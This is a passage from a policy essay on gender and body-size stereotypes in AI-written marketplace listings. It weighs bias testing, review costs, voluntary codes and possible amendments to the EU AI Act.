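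Results from job advertisements are more encouraging. In *Foundation Models at Work* (2025), rewriting advertisements for fairness narrowed a measured gender gap in candidate matching for four of five occupations. In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) tested real readers by randomly assigning gender-neutral wording to advertisements on a Spanish-language technology job platform, and the neutral advertisements attracted more women. This is rare field evidence that editing gendered wording changes what people do. However, applying for a job takes far more thought than skimming a coat listing, and Spanish grammar marks gender much more than English does.

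### Filters and tests before release

A company could easily build a phrase filter from a list like the one Kelly and colleagues used. Their body-size phrases appeared in 14.3 per cent of clothing descriptions from eBay's own model. If the tool discarded each flagged draft and wrote another with the same chance of a flag, it would need an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.143), or about 1.17, drafts per listing, which is only about a sixth more computing. A model blocked from writing "fits most women" may instead write "suits nearly everyone", which the filter would miss, so someone has to read the replacements and extend the list.

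The provider should run counterfactual tests, which change one fact about a product and compare the resulting drafts, before every release, because a new model or a reworded instruction can bring back an old problem. Switching only the department can miss exclusionary wording that appears in both men's and women's listings, such as a claim that a garment fits everyone, so the provider should also switch the size, for example from 4 to 24. It should decide before testing how large a difference would stop the release, because a team with a launch date will be tempted to accept whatever it finds.

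### Reviewing 100,000 listings

Suppose the tool writes 100,000 descriptions and 1.2 per cent of them, or 1,200, contain a real problem. A detector catches 90 per cent of the problems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the clean texts:

- real problems flagged: 0.90 × 1,200 = 1,080
- clean texts flagged: 0.10 × 98,800 = 9,880
- total flagged: 10,960

Only about one flag in ten marks a real problem, even though the detector is right 90 per cent of the time both on text that contains a problem and on text that doesn't. Checking the flags takes about 91 hours at 30 seconds each, and the detector still misses 120 problems.

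| Real problems | Clean texts wrongly flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 10% | 10,960 | 10% | 91 hours |
| 1.2% | 1% | 2,068 | 52% | 17 hours |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10,080 | 1% | 84 hours |

If the earlier measures work (last row), reviewers do nearly as much reading but find only 90 problems instead of 1,080, which makes it tempting to stop checking or to approve everything.

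The detector is still worth having, because finding 1,080 problems by reading random listings would take about 750 hours. A random sample is better for tracking the overall rate because it also includes listings the detector did not flag. Reading 1,000 listings would take just over eight hours and find about 12 problems, and the estimated rate would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. A sample that size could show a tripling of the rate, but not a rise from 1.2 to 1.5 per cent.

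Thirty seconds may be optimistic. Fox and Schuster, in *From Stereotypes to Strategy*, recommend a "2 + 2 rule" for AI-generated designs, with two reviewers from different technical backgrounds and two with different cultural perspectives. With four reviewers, the 91 hours would become 365. The rule suits an advertising campaign or a small sample of listings better than a marketplace's whole output.

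Complaints cost much less to collect. The provider should store the model version and the seller's input with each one so it can reproduce the text. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of how common a problem is, because a shopper may report an insulting phrase, but hardly anyone will report a pattern spread over many listings.

### Where corrections go wrong

Removing "women's" from a coat's entire listing could hide it from buyers who search for "women's coat". The marketplace can avoid this by keeping the word in the title and search filters. The search engine may still contain stereotypes of its own. *Fire Dragon and Unicorn Princess* (2022) found that shopping sites suggested gendered searches for children's products, and warns that a search engine can keep such categories after a shop removes them from its pages. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models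 for Advertising Relevance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) found gender stereotypes in models that judge how well an advertisement matches a search.

Reviewers also disagree about what excludes people. Fox and Schuster interviewed eleven communications professionals in Germany in late 2024. Some saw inclusive communication as a moral duty, while one thought people had become "hypersensitive". Another accepted an AI image of a young, slim, blonde white woman as completely natural at first and saw the problem only later. A majority vote doesn't solve this, because a phrase that treats most people as the norm will seem normal to most reviewers.

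Companies can also use a model to review for bias, but its scores may differ from human judgements. *Fifty Shades of Bias* (2023) compared bias scores based on human judgements with GPT-4's. For a sentence about John providing for his family with his "hard-earned salary", the human score was 0.278 and GPT-4's was 0.166. For another sentence, the scores were 0.39 and 0.65 respectively. Because GPT-4 was too lenient in one case and too strict in the other, a company can't correct the scoring just by moving the threshold.

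Corrections can also go too far. In February 2024 Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people after the chatbot produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. An adjustment meant to make ordinary pictures more varied had also changed historical ones.

*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) measured a similar effect. Instructions to avoid bias made videos of male-dominated occupations more balanced, but videos of nurses and elementary school teachers became even more strongly female. The instructions seem to have added women everywhere, even where they were already the majority. A provider should check each product category separately, because the average can improve while some categories get worse.

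### What marketers say they do

Surveys give very different figures for human review, partly because they ask different questions.

- In a survey of more than 500 experts for IAB's *State of Data 2025* (2025), a report by an advertising trade body, 33 per cent used or planned mandatory human oversight of AI output, according to MediaPost's *IAB Benchmarks AI Adoption, Evolving Impact On Advertising*. Bias audits were among the 18 options but not in the top five, so no more than 33 per cent can have chosen them.
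- The Unstereotype Alliance's *3Cs Playbook* (2026) cites a figure of 51 per cent of marketers using human oversight to test AI-generated content.
- Markup AI's *The AI Trust Gap* (2025) reports that 77 per cent relied on a mix of manual review and spot checks. Markup AI sells software for checking content, so it benefits if manual review looks inadequate.

Even the highest figure doesn't show that anyone looks for stereotypes, since a reviewer may check only facts and brand style. Deadlines can also weaken review. *Optimizely study finds marketers cut corners on AI* (Salivio, 2026) reports a software company's survey in which 25 per cent of marketers knowingly published off-brand AI text when time was short. Marketers who let through text that hurts their own brand are unlikely to hold back a listing over a subtle stereotype.

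Fox and Schuster's interviews explain why a company might know about a problem and leave it alone. Guidelines on bias were rare, and clients had the final decision. One manager said you are paid to spend "one minute" on the question, not eight hours. The interviews covered only eleven people, too few to represent an industry.

### Risk cards and voluntary codes

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposes risk cards, short structured records that each describe one way a language model can cause harm. Each card names the risk, gives evidence or a realistic scenario, lists who could suffer and how, states what must happen for the harm to occur, and includes real examples of prompts and output. The categories a card can use include exclusionary norms.

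A risk card for the listing tool might describe how a draft presents one size as normal, name shoppers of other sizes as the people affected, and note that the harm occurs only if a seller publishes the draft. This would help a new employee understand why "fits most women" is on the filter list. But a card doesn't include a pass mark, and no marketplace appears to have published a card for its listing tool. Kelly and colleagues mention risk cards as a useful approach but don't report that eBay uses them.

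The *3Cs Playbook* is the closest thing to an industry code on stereotypes in AI marketing. It comes from the Unstereotype Alliance, an advertising industry group that UN Women convened in 2017, and companies such as Mars, Unilever and Microsoft helped write it. It sensibly advises marketers to compare outputs in batches and side by side. However, it states that it is not meant for generating images or content directly with AI, which is what a listing tool does. It also describes no outside checks and no penalty for ignoring it.

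As evidence that generative AI reinforces bias, the playbook cites a 2021 analysis that found gender bias in 44 per cent of 133 AI systems. The analysis predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how today's copywriting tools behave.

Many advertising bodies and companies also have their own AI policies, and IAPP's *The ethical use of AI in advertising* lists bias among the risks they often name. Testing for bias is much harder than naming it as a risk. No voluntary code of conduct under Article 95 of the AI Act appears to cover sales copy. The UK's advertising regulator judges advertisements but not the tools used to write them.

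### Whether companies have enough reason to act

The usual commercial argument for inclusive advertising is that it increases sales. The Unstereotype Alliance reports that brands with more inclusive advertising have 3.46 per cent higher short-term sales and 16.26 per cent higher long-term sales. UNRIC's *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people*, an article from the UN's information service for Western Europe, treats this as proof of a positive effect. A comparison between brands can't prove that the advertising caused the higher sales, because successful brands may have more money for careful advertising. The figures also concern only brands, so the argument doesn't extend to someone selling one used coat, who has no brand to protect.

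A marketplace has more reason to act than its sellers do, because a shopper who can't wear one seller's dress may buy something else on the site, or leave if the listings keep annoying her. But the marketplace gains nothing from protecting people who never shop there, such as a girl whose parents choose her clothes after reading that girls like to look pretty. If stereotyped listings sell better, the marketplace even has a reason to keep them.

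Companies therefore probably have enough incentive to take the cheap measures, especially where these also improve the copy. Removing an unnecessary field, filtering out "fits most women" and testing a new model all cost little compared with building the tool. The incentive to review listings continuously is probably weaker. At the rates in the example, screening the 300 million listings that eBay says sellers have created with its AI would take about 274,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 160 people, and most of the benefit would go to people who pay eBay nothing for it.

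eBay did let researchers examine its tool and publish unflattering results, so commercial interest doesn't always lead to silence. But one study of models from 2023 and 2024 can't tell shoppers or regulators how the current tool behaves. A marketplace that already tests each release could publish the results at almost no extra cost, and none appears to do so.

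## Whether the Act should cover cumulative harm

Companies have some reason to check what their listing tools write, but the AI Act doesn't require them to check or to publish what they find. Several scholars and a Swedish government agency argue that the Act misses harm that builds up slowly. Most of their examples concern other uses of AI, so their arguments need testing on a use as mild as writing a coat listing.

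### Arguments that the tiers miss slow harm

Smuha, who distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm, gives three reasons why individual complaints protect society poorly. People may not know that an AI system has affected them, which she calls the knowledge gap problem. If they do, their own loss may be too small to justify a challenge (the threshold problem). They may also accept the practice because they gain from it, even though other people lose (the egocentrism problem).

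All three apply to the listing tool. A shopper can't see that the tool seldom links women's sunglasses with hiking, and even if she could, she would have no loss worth suing over. The seller sees the text before anyone else but has no reason to complain about a tool that saves time. Responsibility is spread among the model's developer, the marketplace and thousands of sellers.

Smuha looks for remedies in environmental law, where the same difficulties arise. One discharge into a river may be almost harmless, and people downstream may be unable to prove an injury. EU law therefore includes protections that don't depend on proof of injury. Projects likely to have significant effects on the environment need an impact assessment, and the public can comment on it before the authorities decide. The European Environment Agency publishes independent data. Anyone can request environmental information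 from public authorities without giving a reason, and members of the public can challenge unlawful decisions without showing that they suffered harm. Smuha proposes similar assessments, monitoring and rights for AI.

Smuha's monitoring proposal suits listings best. The rights she describes mainly concern AI that public authorities use, and no authority approves a listing tool, so there would be no decision to challenge. But a society's stereotypes are harder to measure than nitrate in a river because they have no accepted unit. Smuha acknowledges this and suggests breaking abstract interests into measurable parts, as existing indices do for the rule of law. For listings, an agency could count phrases such as "fits most women" and compare descriptions of the same coat for men and women. This would measure stereotypes in the listings, but not the harm they cause to society.

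Elgesem (2023), in *The AI Act and the risks posed by generative AI models*, criticises how the Act identifies risk. He asks who decides to use a technology, who benefits from it and who bears the risk. The most troubling cases are those where one party decides and benefits while another bears the consequences, as when an employer uses software to reject applicants. The Act deals with such cases by naming the situation and requiring safeguards for the vulnerable people in it.

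Elgesem argues that generative models can divide the roles in the same unfair way, but that nobody can list the situations or the people in advance. If someone uses a model to write extremist propaganda, the main danger is to people whom the text later radicalises, not to the user. Assessing each product built on the model doesn't solve this, because the assessor would still be looking for vulnerable people in a particular situation.

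Elgesem was writing about the Council's November 2022 draft, and mainly about disinformation. The final Act partly addresses his concern with duties for developers of the most capable models, although these probably do not cover stereotyped sales copy. His remedy, requiring developers to keep their models mostly truthful, would not help either, because calling sunglasses ideal for errands is not false. But his account of the problem does apply to product listings. The person most affected by a description of girls' jeans may be a girl who never reads it but whose parents do, and no use listed in Annex III involves anyone in her position.

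Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, objects that Annex III omits recommender systems, chatbots, pricing algorithms and AI in the media. She also argues that European liability law focuses on material damage, while much of the harm from AI is immaterial and falls on society. One of her examples is the "societal cost of sexist online advertisements", which a court would struggle to value in money. Companies might also treat damages as a cost of doing business. Wachter would prefer regulators to order redesigns, outside audits or recalls, and she wants providers to test for bias and publish a summary of the results.

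Wachter's case against relying on damages is convincing, but her proposal to add generative AI to Annex III is much too broad for this problem. It would impose the same duties on a tool that polishes birthday greetings as on software that ranks job applicants. She also points out that any duty to test for bias would be difficult to apply, because the Act neither defines bias nor explains how to measure it. She and her colleagues found that 13 of 20 popular bias tests fell short of European and UK discrimination law. A system can pass some tests by "levelling down", or treating every group worse. For example, a listing tool could pass a comparison of boys' and girls' jeans by writing equally useless descriptions for both.

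Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, disputes the label "minimal". Fry's example is an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returns pictures of Black women. Fry argues that reproducing such a stereotype is "not a 'minimal' risk but rather a serious harm", because ideas about who looks professional affect people's careers. The paper names a supervisor, so it is probably student work, and it wrongly lists AI that determines access to education as a banned use, when the Act classes it as high-risk.

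Fry argues more generally that regulators can't multiply probability by severity when they know neither. Someone still has to decide which outcomes count as bad, and that person may never have experienced them. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents the tiers as a measurement, but it doesn't justify a high-risk label, because showing that sales copy poses a high risk would also require estimating the probability that it harms people.

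The Swedish agency, Kommerskollegium, makes the broadest argument. Its April 2026 analysis distinguishes risks to the information people receive, to how they interpret it and to how they behave. The agency argues that a single recommendation does no harm, but a million that push a population towards the same behaviour might. Similarly, Uuk and colleagues found that the academic literature describes systemic risks from AI as mostly cumulative and rarely due to a single source.

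Kommerskollegium's main examples are recommender systems, which pick different content for each user. It notes that language models give broadly similar answers to everyone, so its concern with them is that millions of people may receive the same contested idea as if it were settled. A phrase such as "designed for women" is a good example. The agency also thinks language models may be harder to audit, because a recommender has an explicit target, such as viewing time, while a language model's behaviour emerges from training. This matters less for a listing tool, since anyone with access can generate a thousand descriptions and read them.

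The agency cites large experiments on social networks, including one on political mobilisation with 61 million participants, and says the remaining question is whether such effects are large and persistent enough to need regulation. That confidence is not justified for product descriptions, because nobody has yet shown that they have an effect. The agency also concedes in a footnote that researchers still disagree about the size and impact of filter bubbles, one of its main examples.

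The agency recommends that the EU recognise cumulative harm as a systemic risk and explain how large platforms should assess it under the Digital Services Act. It also recommends enforcing the AI Act's bans on manipulation, improving researchers' access to data, educating consumers and raising the subject in trade talks. It suggests that future rules could require companies, before releasing a product, to assess how it influences behaviour. But it argues that any new measure should follow an assessment showing that officials can monitor, measure and verify the effects.

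### What the Commission can change without a new law

Article 7 of the AI Act, as lawmakers adopted it in 2024, lets the European Commission add uses to Annex III through a delegated act. This is a faster procedure in which the Commission changes part of a law itself, unless Parliament or the Council objects. A new use must meet two conditions:

1. It falls within one of the eight areas already in Annex III.
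2. It poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the uses already listed.

A tool that writes marketing copy fails the first condition because retail is not one of the listed areas. The nearest heading covers employment and "access to self-employment", but the tool doesn't decide who may sell. A lawyer could still argue that the heading applies because weak copy reduces the income of people who sell for a living, though that reading would also cover almost any software that a small business uses.

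The second condition would also be hard to meet. The Commission would have to conclude that software that describes a coat threatens people's rights as much as software that rejects job applicants or assigns credit scores. Article 7 lists criteria for this comparison, and some favour the critics.

| Criterion | Listing tool | Supports high-risk status? |
|---|---|---|
| How widely people use the system | eBay reports more than 300 million listings created with its AI | Yes |
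| Harm so far, or documented concerns | Researchers have found biased wording, but no injured readers | Weakly |
| Ability to affect many people or one group in particular | Wide reach, but an unknown effect on each reader | Partly |
| Human control over the result | Sellers can edit the draft | No |
| Dependence on the result | Shoppers can ignore the description | No |
| Vulnerability of those affected | Usually low, but some listings portray children | Partly |
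| Ease of correction | New copy is easy to change, but a reader's beliefs may not be | Partly |
| Benefits | Sellers save time | No |
| Protection under other EU laws | Little protection against ordinary stereotypes | Yes |

The Act requires the Commission to consider how many people use a system and how many it could affect. But the Commission can't add a use from outside the eight areas to the high-risk list, however many people it affects.

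For the same reason, Wachter overstates the Commission's power when she says it could use delegated acts to add the categories she thinks are missing. Some might fit an existing area, but generative AI as a whole would not. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add a new area.

Article 112 sets dates for considering such changes. The Commission must assess every year whether to amend the uses in Annex III and the list of bans. By August 2028, and every four years afterwards, it must also report on whether Annex III needs new areas and whether Article 50 should cover more systems. By the same date, it must evaluate whether voluntary codes of conduct work for AI systems that are not high-risk. This evaluation is probably the most natural place to raise the problem of sales copy. The Commission could ask whether any marketplace had joined a code, tested its tool and published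 the results, without first deciding that such copy is dangerous.

### The principles Parliament wanted for every system

EU lawmakers came closest to covering slow harm from ordinary AI products on 14 June 2023, when Parliament voted for an amendment that would have applied to all risk tiers. It asked everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six principles: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, and social and environmental well-being. The last principle included monitoring the long-term effects of AI on individuals, society and democracy.

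The amendment would still have required very little of the listing tool. The fairness principle promoted gender equality, but the only biases companies were meant to avoid were those that EU or national law already prohibited, and most stereotypes in sales copy are legal. The principles also would not have created new obligations under the Act, so although a campaign group could have quoted them in a letter to a marketplace, a regulator could not have fined the marketplace for ignoring them.

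The final Act has no such article. Recital 27, in the preamble, includes similar principles but describes them as non-binding and intended to guide voluntary codes. Leaving out the article therefore mattered less than it seems, although a binding article might have given courts and standards bodies a basis for rulings and standards.

### How regulators handle many small risks

Other regulators have long dealt with activities that are harmless individually but harmful together. Black and Baldwin (2012), in *When risk-based regulation aims low*, studied this problem with the environmental regulators of the UK and Ireland. They found that "low risk" in such agencies means low priority, and that the label depends partly on money. An agency may limit the number of risks it calls high to what it can afford to manage, while its departments may exaggerate their own risks to get more staff.

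One example is thousands of farmers who each wash small amounts of effluent into a river when they clean their milking parlours. An inspector who scores one farm at a time will call every farm low-risk. If the inspector scores the cleaning of milking parlours across all the farms as one activity, the same pollution counts as a very large risk.

A regulator could use the same method for listings. A tool that wrote ten million descriptions might deserve attention even though no single description does. Supervising the tool would also take less work than supervising farms, because one provider can correct the wording for all its sellers at once.

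Black and Baldwin also separate activities that are low-risk by nature from those that are low-risk only because someone controls them. A template that inserts a coat's brand and size into a fixed, neutral sentence is low-risk by nature. A language model with a filter that removes its worst phrases is low-risk only because of that control, and its output could change if the provider replaced the model or dropped the filter. A regulator could leave the template alone and ask the language model's provider to retest the product after major changes.

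Scoring every small risk precisely would use up the money that the low-risk category is meant to save. Black and Baldwin therefore propose a simple matrix that sorts cases by the nature of the risk and of the business. For listing tools, the number of published descriptions would be a cheap first criterion. It would not measure how biased the descriptions are, but a regulator could use it to decide which tools to examine.

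The farming example is a good argument for assessing tools instead of single texts, but it does not show that the harm from stereotyped listings builds up as effluent does in a river. Scientists can measure pollution in the river, but the evidence about effects on readers comes from short experiments with material other than listings. It is therefore uncertain what an assessment would find.

### Arguments against a new duty

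People in the advertising industry sometimes say there is nothing to regulate. In a 2024 conference report by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Sachiko Scheuing of the marketing company Acxiom describes the risk in advertising as a choice of whether to show an advertisement, and says it has "nothing to do with real harm to the individual". Nathalie Laneret of the advertising company Criteo expects the Act to leave most day-to-day marketing alone.

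Both women work for companies that benefit from light rules, but that doesn't make them wrong. No study has identified anyone injured by a generated product description. However, Scheuing is describing how advertisements are targeted, whereas a company that generates text also decides what they say. Smuha would also expect societal harm to occur without identifiable individual victims. Her account can't replace evidence, but it means the lack of such victims doesn't settle the matter. Kai Zenner, who worked on the Act for a member of the European Parliament, suggested at the same event that negotiators might have found more uses "under the radar" if they had not been rushing to finish.

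Proof is a more serious problem, because a regulator who can't separate the effect of listings from that of films, schools and families can't say how much harm a rule would prevent. Kommerskollegium, which is sympathetic to action, accepts that behavioural and cognitive harm is hard to define, prove and attribute. Defenders of a new duty can reply that safety law often applies before harm occurs and doesn't require proof of injury in each case. They can also argue from the text alone, since counterfactual tests can prove that a tool describes the same jeans differently for boys and girls. That could justify a duty to report the difference, but not a fine for changing children's ambitions, because nobody has shown that the descriptions do this.

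The most practical objection is the burden of compliance. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, interviewed companies and civil society groups about the Act and held a workshop with 15 participants. Companies broadly supported the Act's aims but complained of vague definitions, duplicated paperwork and a disproportionate burden on small firms. Those complaints mostly concern duties for high-risk systems. Extending even a fraction of those duties to every copywriting tool would cover a huge number of products, most of them probably harmless.

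A threshold would remove most of this burden. Suppose a basic test takes 40 hours of work and each provider releases two new versions a year. If 10,000 providers had to comply, they would spend 800,000 hours a year on testing. If the duty applied only to the 50 largest, the total would be 4,000 hours, about a year's work for two or three people. These numbers are invented, but the saving would be large wherever a few tools produce most of the copy. The EU already uses such a threshold in the Digital Services Act.

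A threshold would not resolve the objection that regulation threatens freedom of expression. A state that decides which descriptions of women are acceptable is still judging lawful speech, and people sincerely disagree about phrases such as "boys and girls". China illustrates the danger. Kommerskollegium compared it with the EU and the United States and found it the most able to act against lawful but socially harmful content, through a system of state control that Kommerskollegium calls incompatible with democratic values.

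A duty to test and publish would restrict speech much less than a ban, because sellers could still write whatever they liked. A language model has no opinion to suppress, although the seller who publishes its text has a right to free expression. The EU already makes advertisers substantiate some claims. But the duty would still put pressure on providers, and those that expect bad headlines may remove any phrase that someone could criticise, including useful ones. The duty would be easier to defend if it left out any official list of forbidden words and let readers judge the published examples.

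The Act's legal basis is a further difficulty. The EU adopted it mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures that help the internal market work but does not give the EU a general power to improve society. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice used this limit to strike down a broad ban on tobacco advertising, because the ban did not do enough to remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. Lawmakers later passed a narrower ban, which the court upheld.

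Smuha's history of environmental law offers a partial reply. The EU first regulated pollution under its internal-market powers, because different national standards could obstruct trade, and only later gained an explicit power over the environment. Differences between Spanish and German law on sexist advertising could support a similar argument, but they would justify a common advertising rule better than a special duty for AI.

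This leads to an objection about equal treatment, because a copywriter can write "designed for women" repeatedly without testing anything. If only AI tools had to be tested, a shop could avoid the duty by having an employee write the same words into a template. Shoppers would still see the stereotype, so the rule would penalise the use of AI rather than stereotyping.

The usual reply is that one tool can write for far more sellers than one person can, so its patterns of wording spread further. That is a good reason to treat a large provider differently from a single copywriter, but it justifies treating AI copy as a whole more strictly than human copy only if AI copy is worse or more uniform. Nobody has compared the two on a live marketplace, and until someone does, this objection is hard to overcome. A rule covering all the listings on a large platform, whether people or AI wrote them, would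 avoid it.

### Which way the Digital Omnibus moved the law

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 as part of a programme to simplify EU rules. The political background was a 2024 report in which Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, argued that Europe needed to align regulation better with innovation. Civil society groups in a study by Hacker, Kilian and Costas warned that simplification must not weaken people's rights.

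The amendment lightened or delayed the Act's duties for most companies. But it also added bans, such as the one on "nudification" apps, which show that lawmakers were willing to tighten the Act where the harm was severe and the victims were identifiable. Stereotyped sales copy does not cause severe harm or have identifiable victims.

The amendment acknowledges that harmful bias can arise outside the high-risk list, which reformers can cite, but the provider of a listing tool still has no duty to look for bias. Parliament and the Council have spent a year reducing and delaying obligations, so they seem unlikely to add one for such tools soon. But they can act quickly when they agree, as they did on the amendment, which took about eight months from proposal to law.

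### What each option would require of the listing tool

| Option | What the provider would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk status | Manage risks, examine data for bias, keep records, arrange human oversight, register the tool and monitor it after release | Very heavy, with no clear standard for acceptable copy |
| Light testing duty | Test paired products before each major release and publish the results | Measures wording, not harm |
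| Platform-level monitoring | Let the marketplace sample its listings, including those people wrote | Covers only platforms above a size limit |
| Public research | Share data and cooperate with experiments | Slow, and prevents nothing by itself |
| No change | Mark the text as AI-generated and obey other laws | Leaves the main facts unknown |

High-risk status would be the worst fit. Its data rules could require a provider to examine training data for bias, but the Act sets no limit on how often dress descriptions may make assumptions about body size. Human oversight would also add little, since sellers can already read each draft and the problem often appears only across many drafts. The provider could complete extensive documentation and still publish the same descriptions.

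A light testing duty would address the text itself. The provider could run counterfactual tests on a random sample of products and publish the differences with examples, without having to reach a particular score. Shoppers, journalists and rival marketplaces could then compare tools, which they can't do now. An outside body should draw the sample, because the provider might choose easy products or design the tool to pass the test. Any such duty would require amending the Act. Nobody can yet say how much harm it would prevent, so the case for it depends on whether better information is worth the modest cost.

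Platform-level monitoring would treat human and AI copy alike. Regulators could begin without a new law by asking designated marketplaces to consider stereotypes in their yearly assessments under the Digital Services Act, as Kommerskollegium recommends for behavioural influence in general. A marketplace could still reasonably conclude that the risk is not systemic. This option would also not cover eBay, unless the Commission has designated it since the end of 2025 or lawmakers lower the size threshold.

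Public research should come first, because every other option depends on facts that nobody has. An agency or university could compare matched human and AI listings within months if marketplaces shared their data. The experiment on readers would take longer. Researchers who began in 2027 could probably have the comparison of listings and some early results from readers ready for the Commission's reviews in August 2028, but they could not have evidence about effects over ten years by then.

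Kommerskollegium warns that a regulator who waits for identifiable harm may act too late to reverse a change in society. That danger is smaller for listings than for a chemical that stays in the soil, because new descriptions are easy to correct, though readers' beliefs may take longer to change back. If AI copy contained many more stereotypes than comparable human copy, a light testing duty for the largest tools would be reasonable even before the reader experiment was finished. If the two were about equally stereotyped, a special rule for AI would be hard to justify, and the EU would do better to consider whether it wants stricter rules for all advertising.
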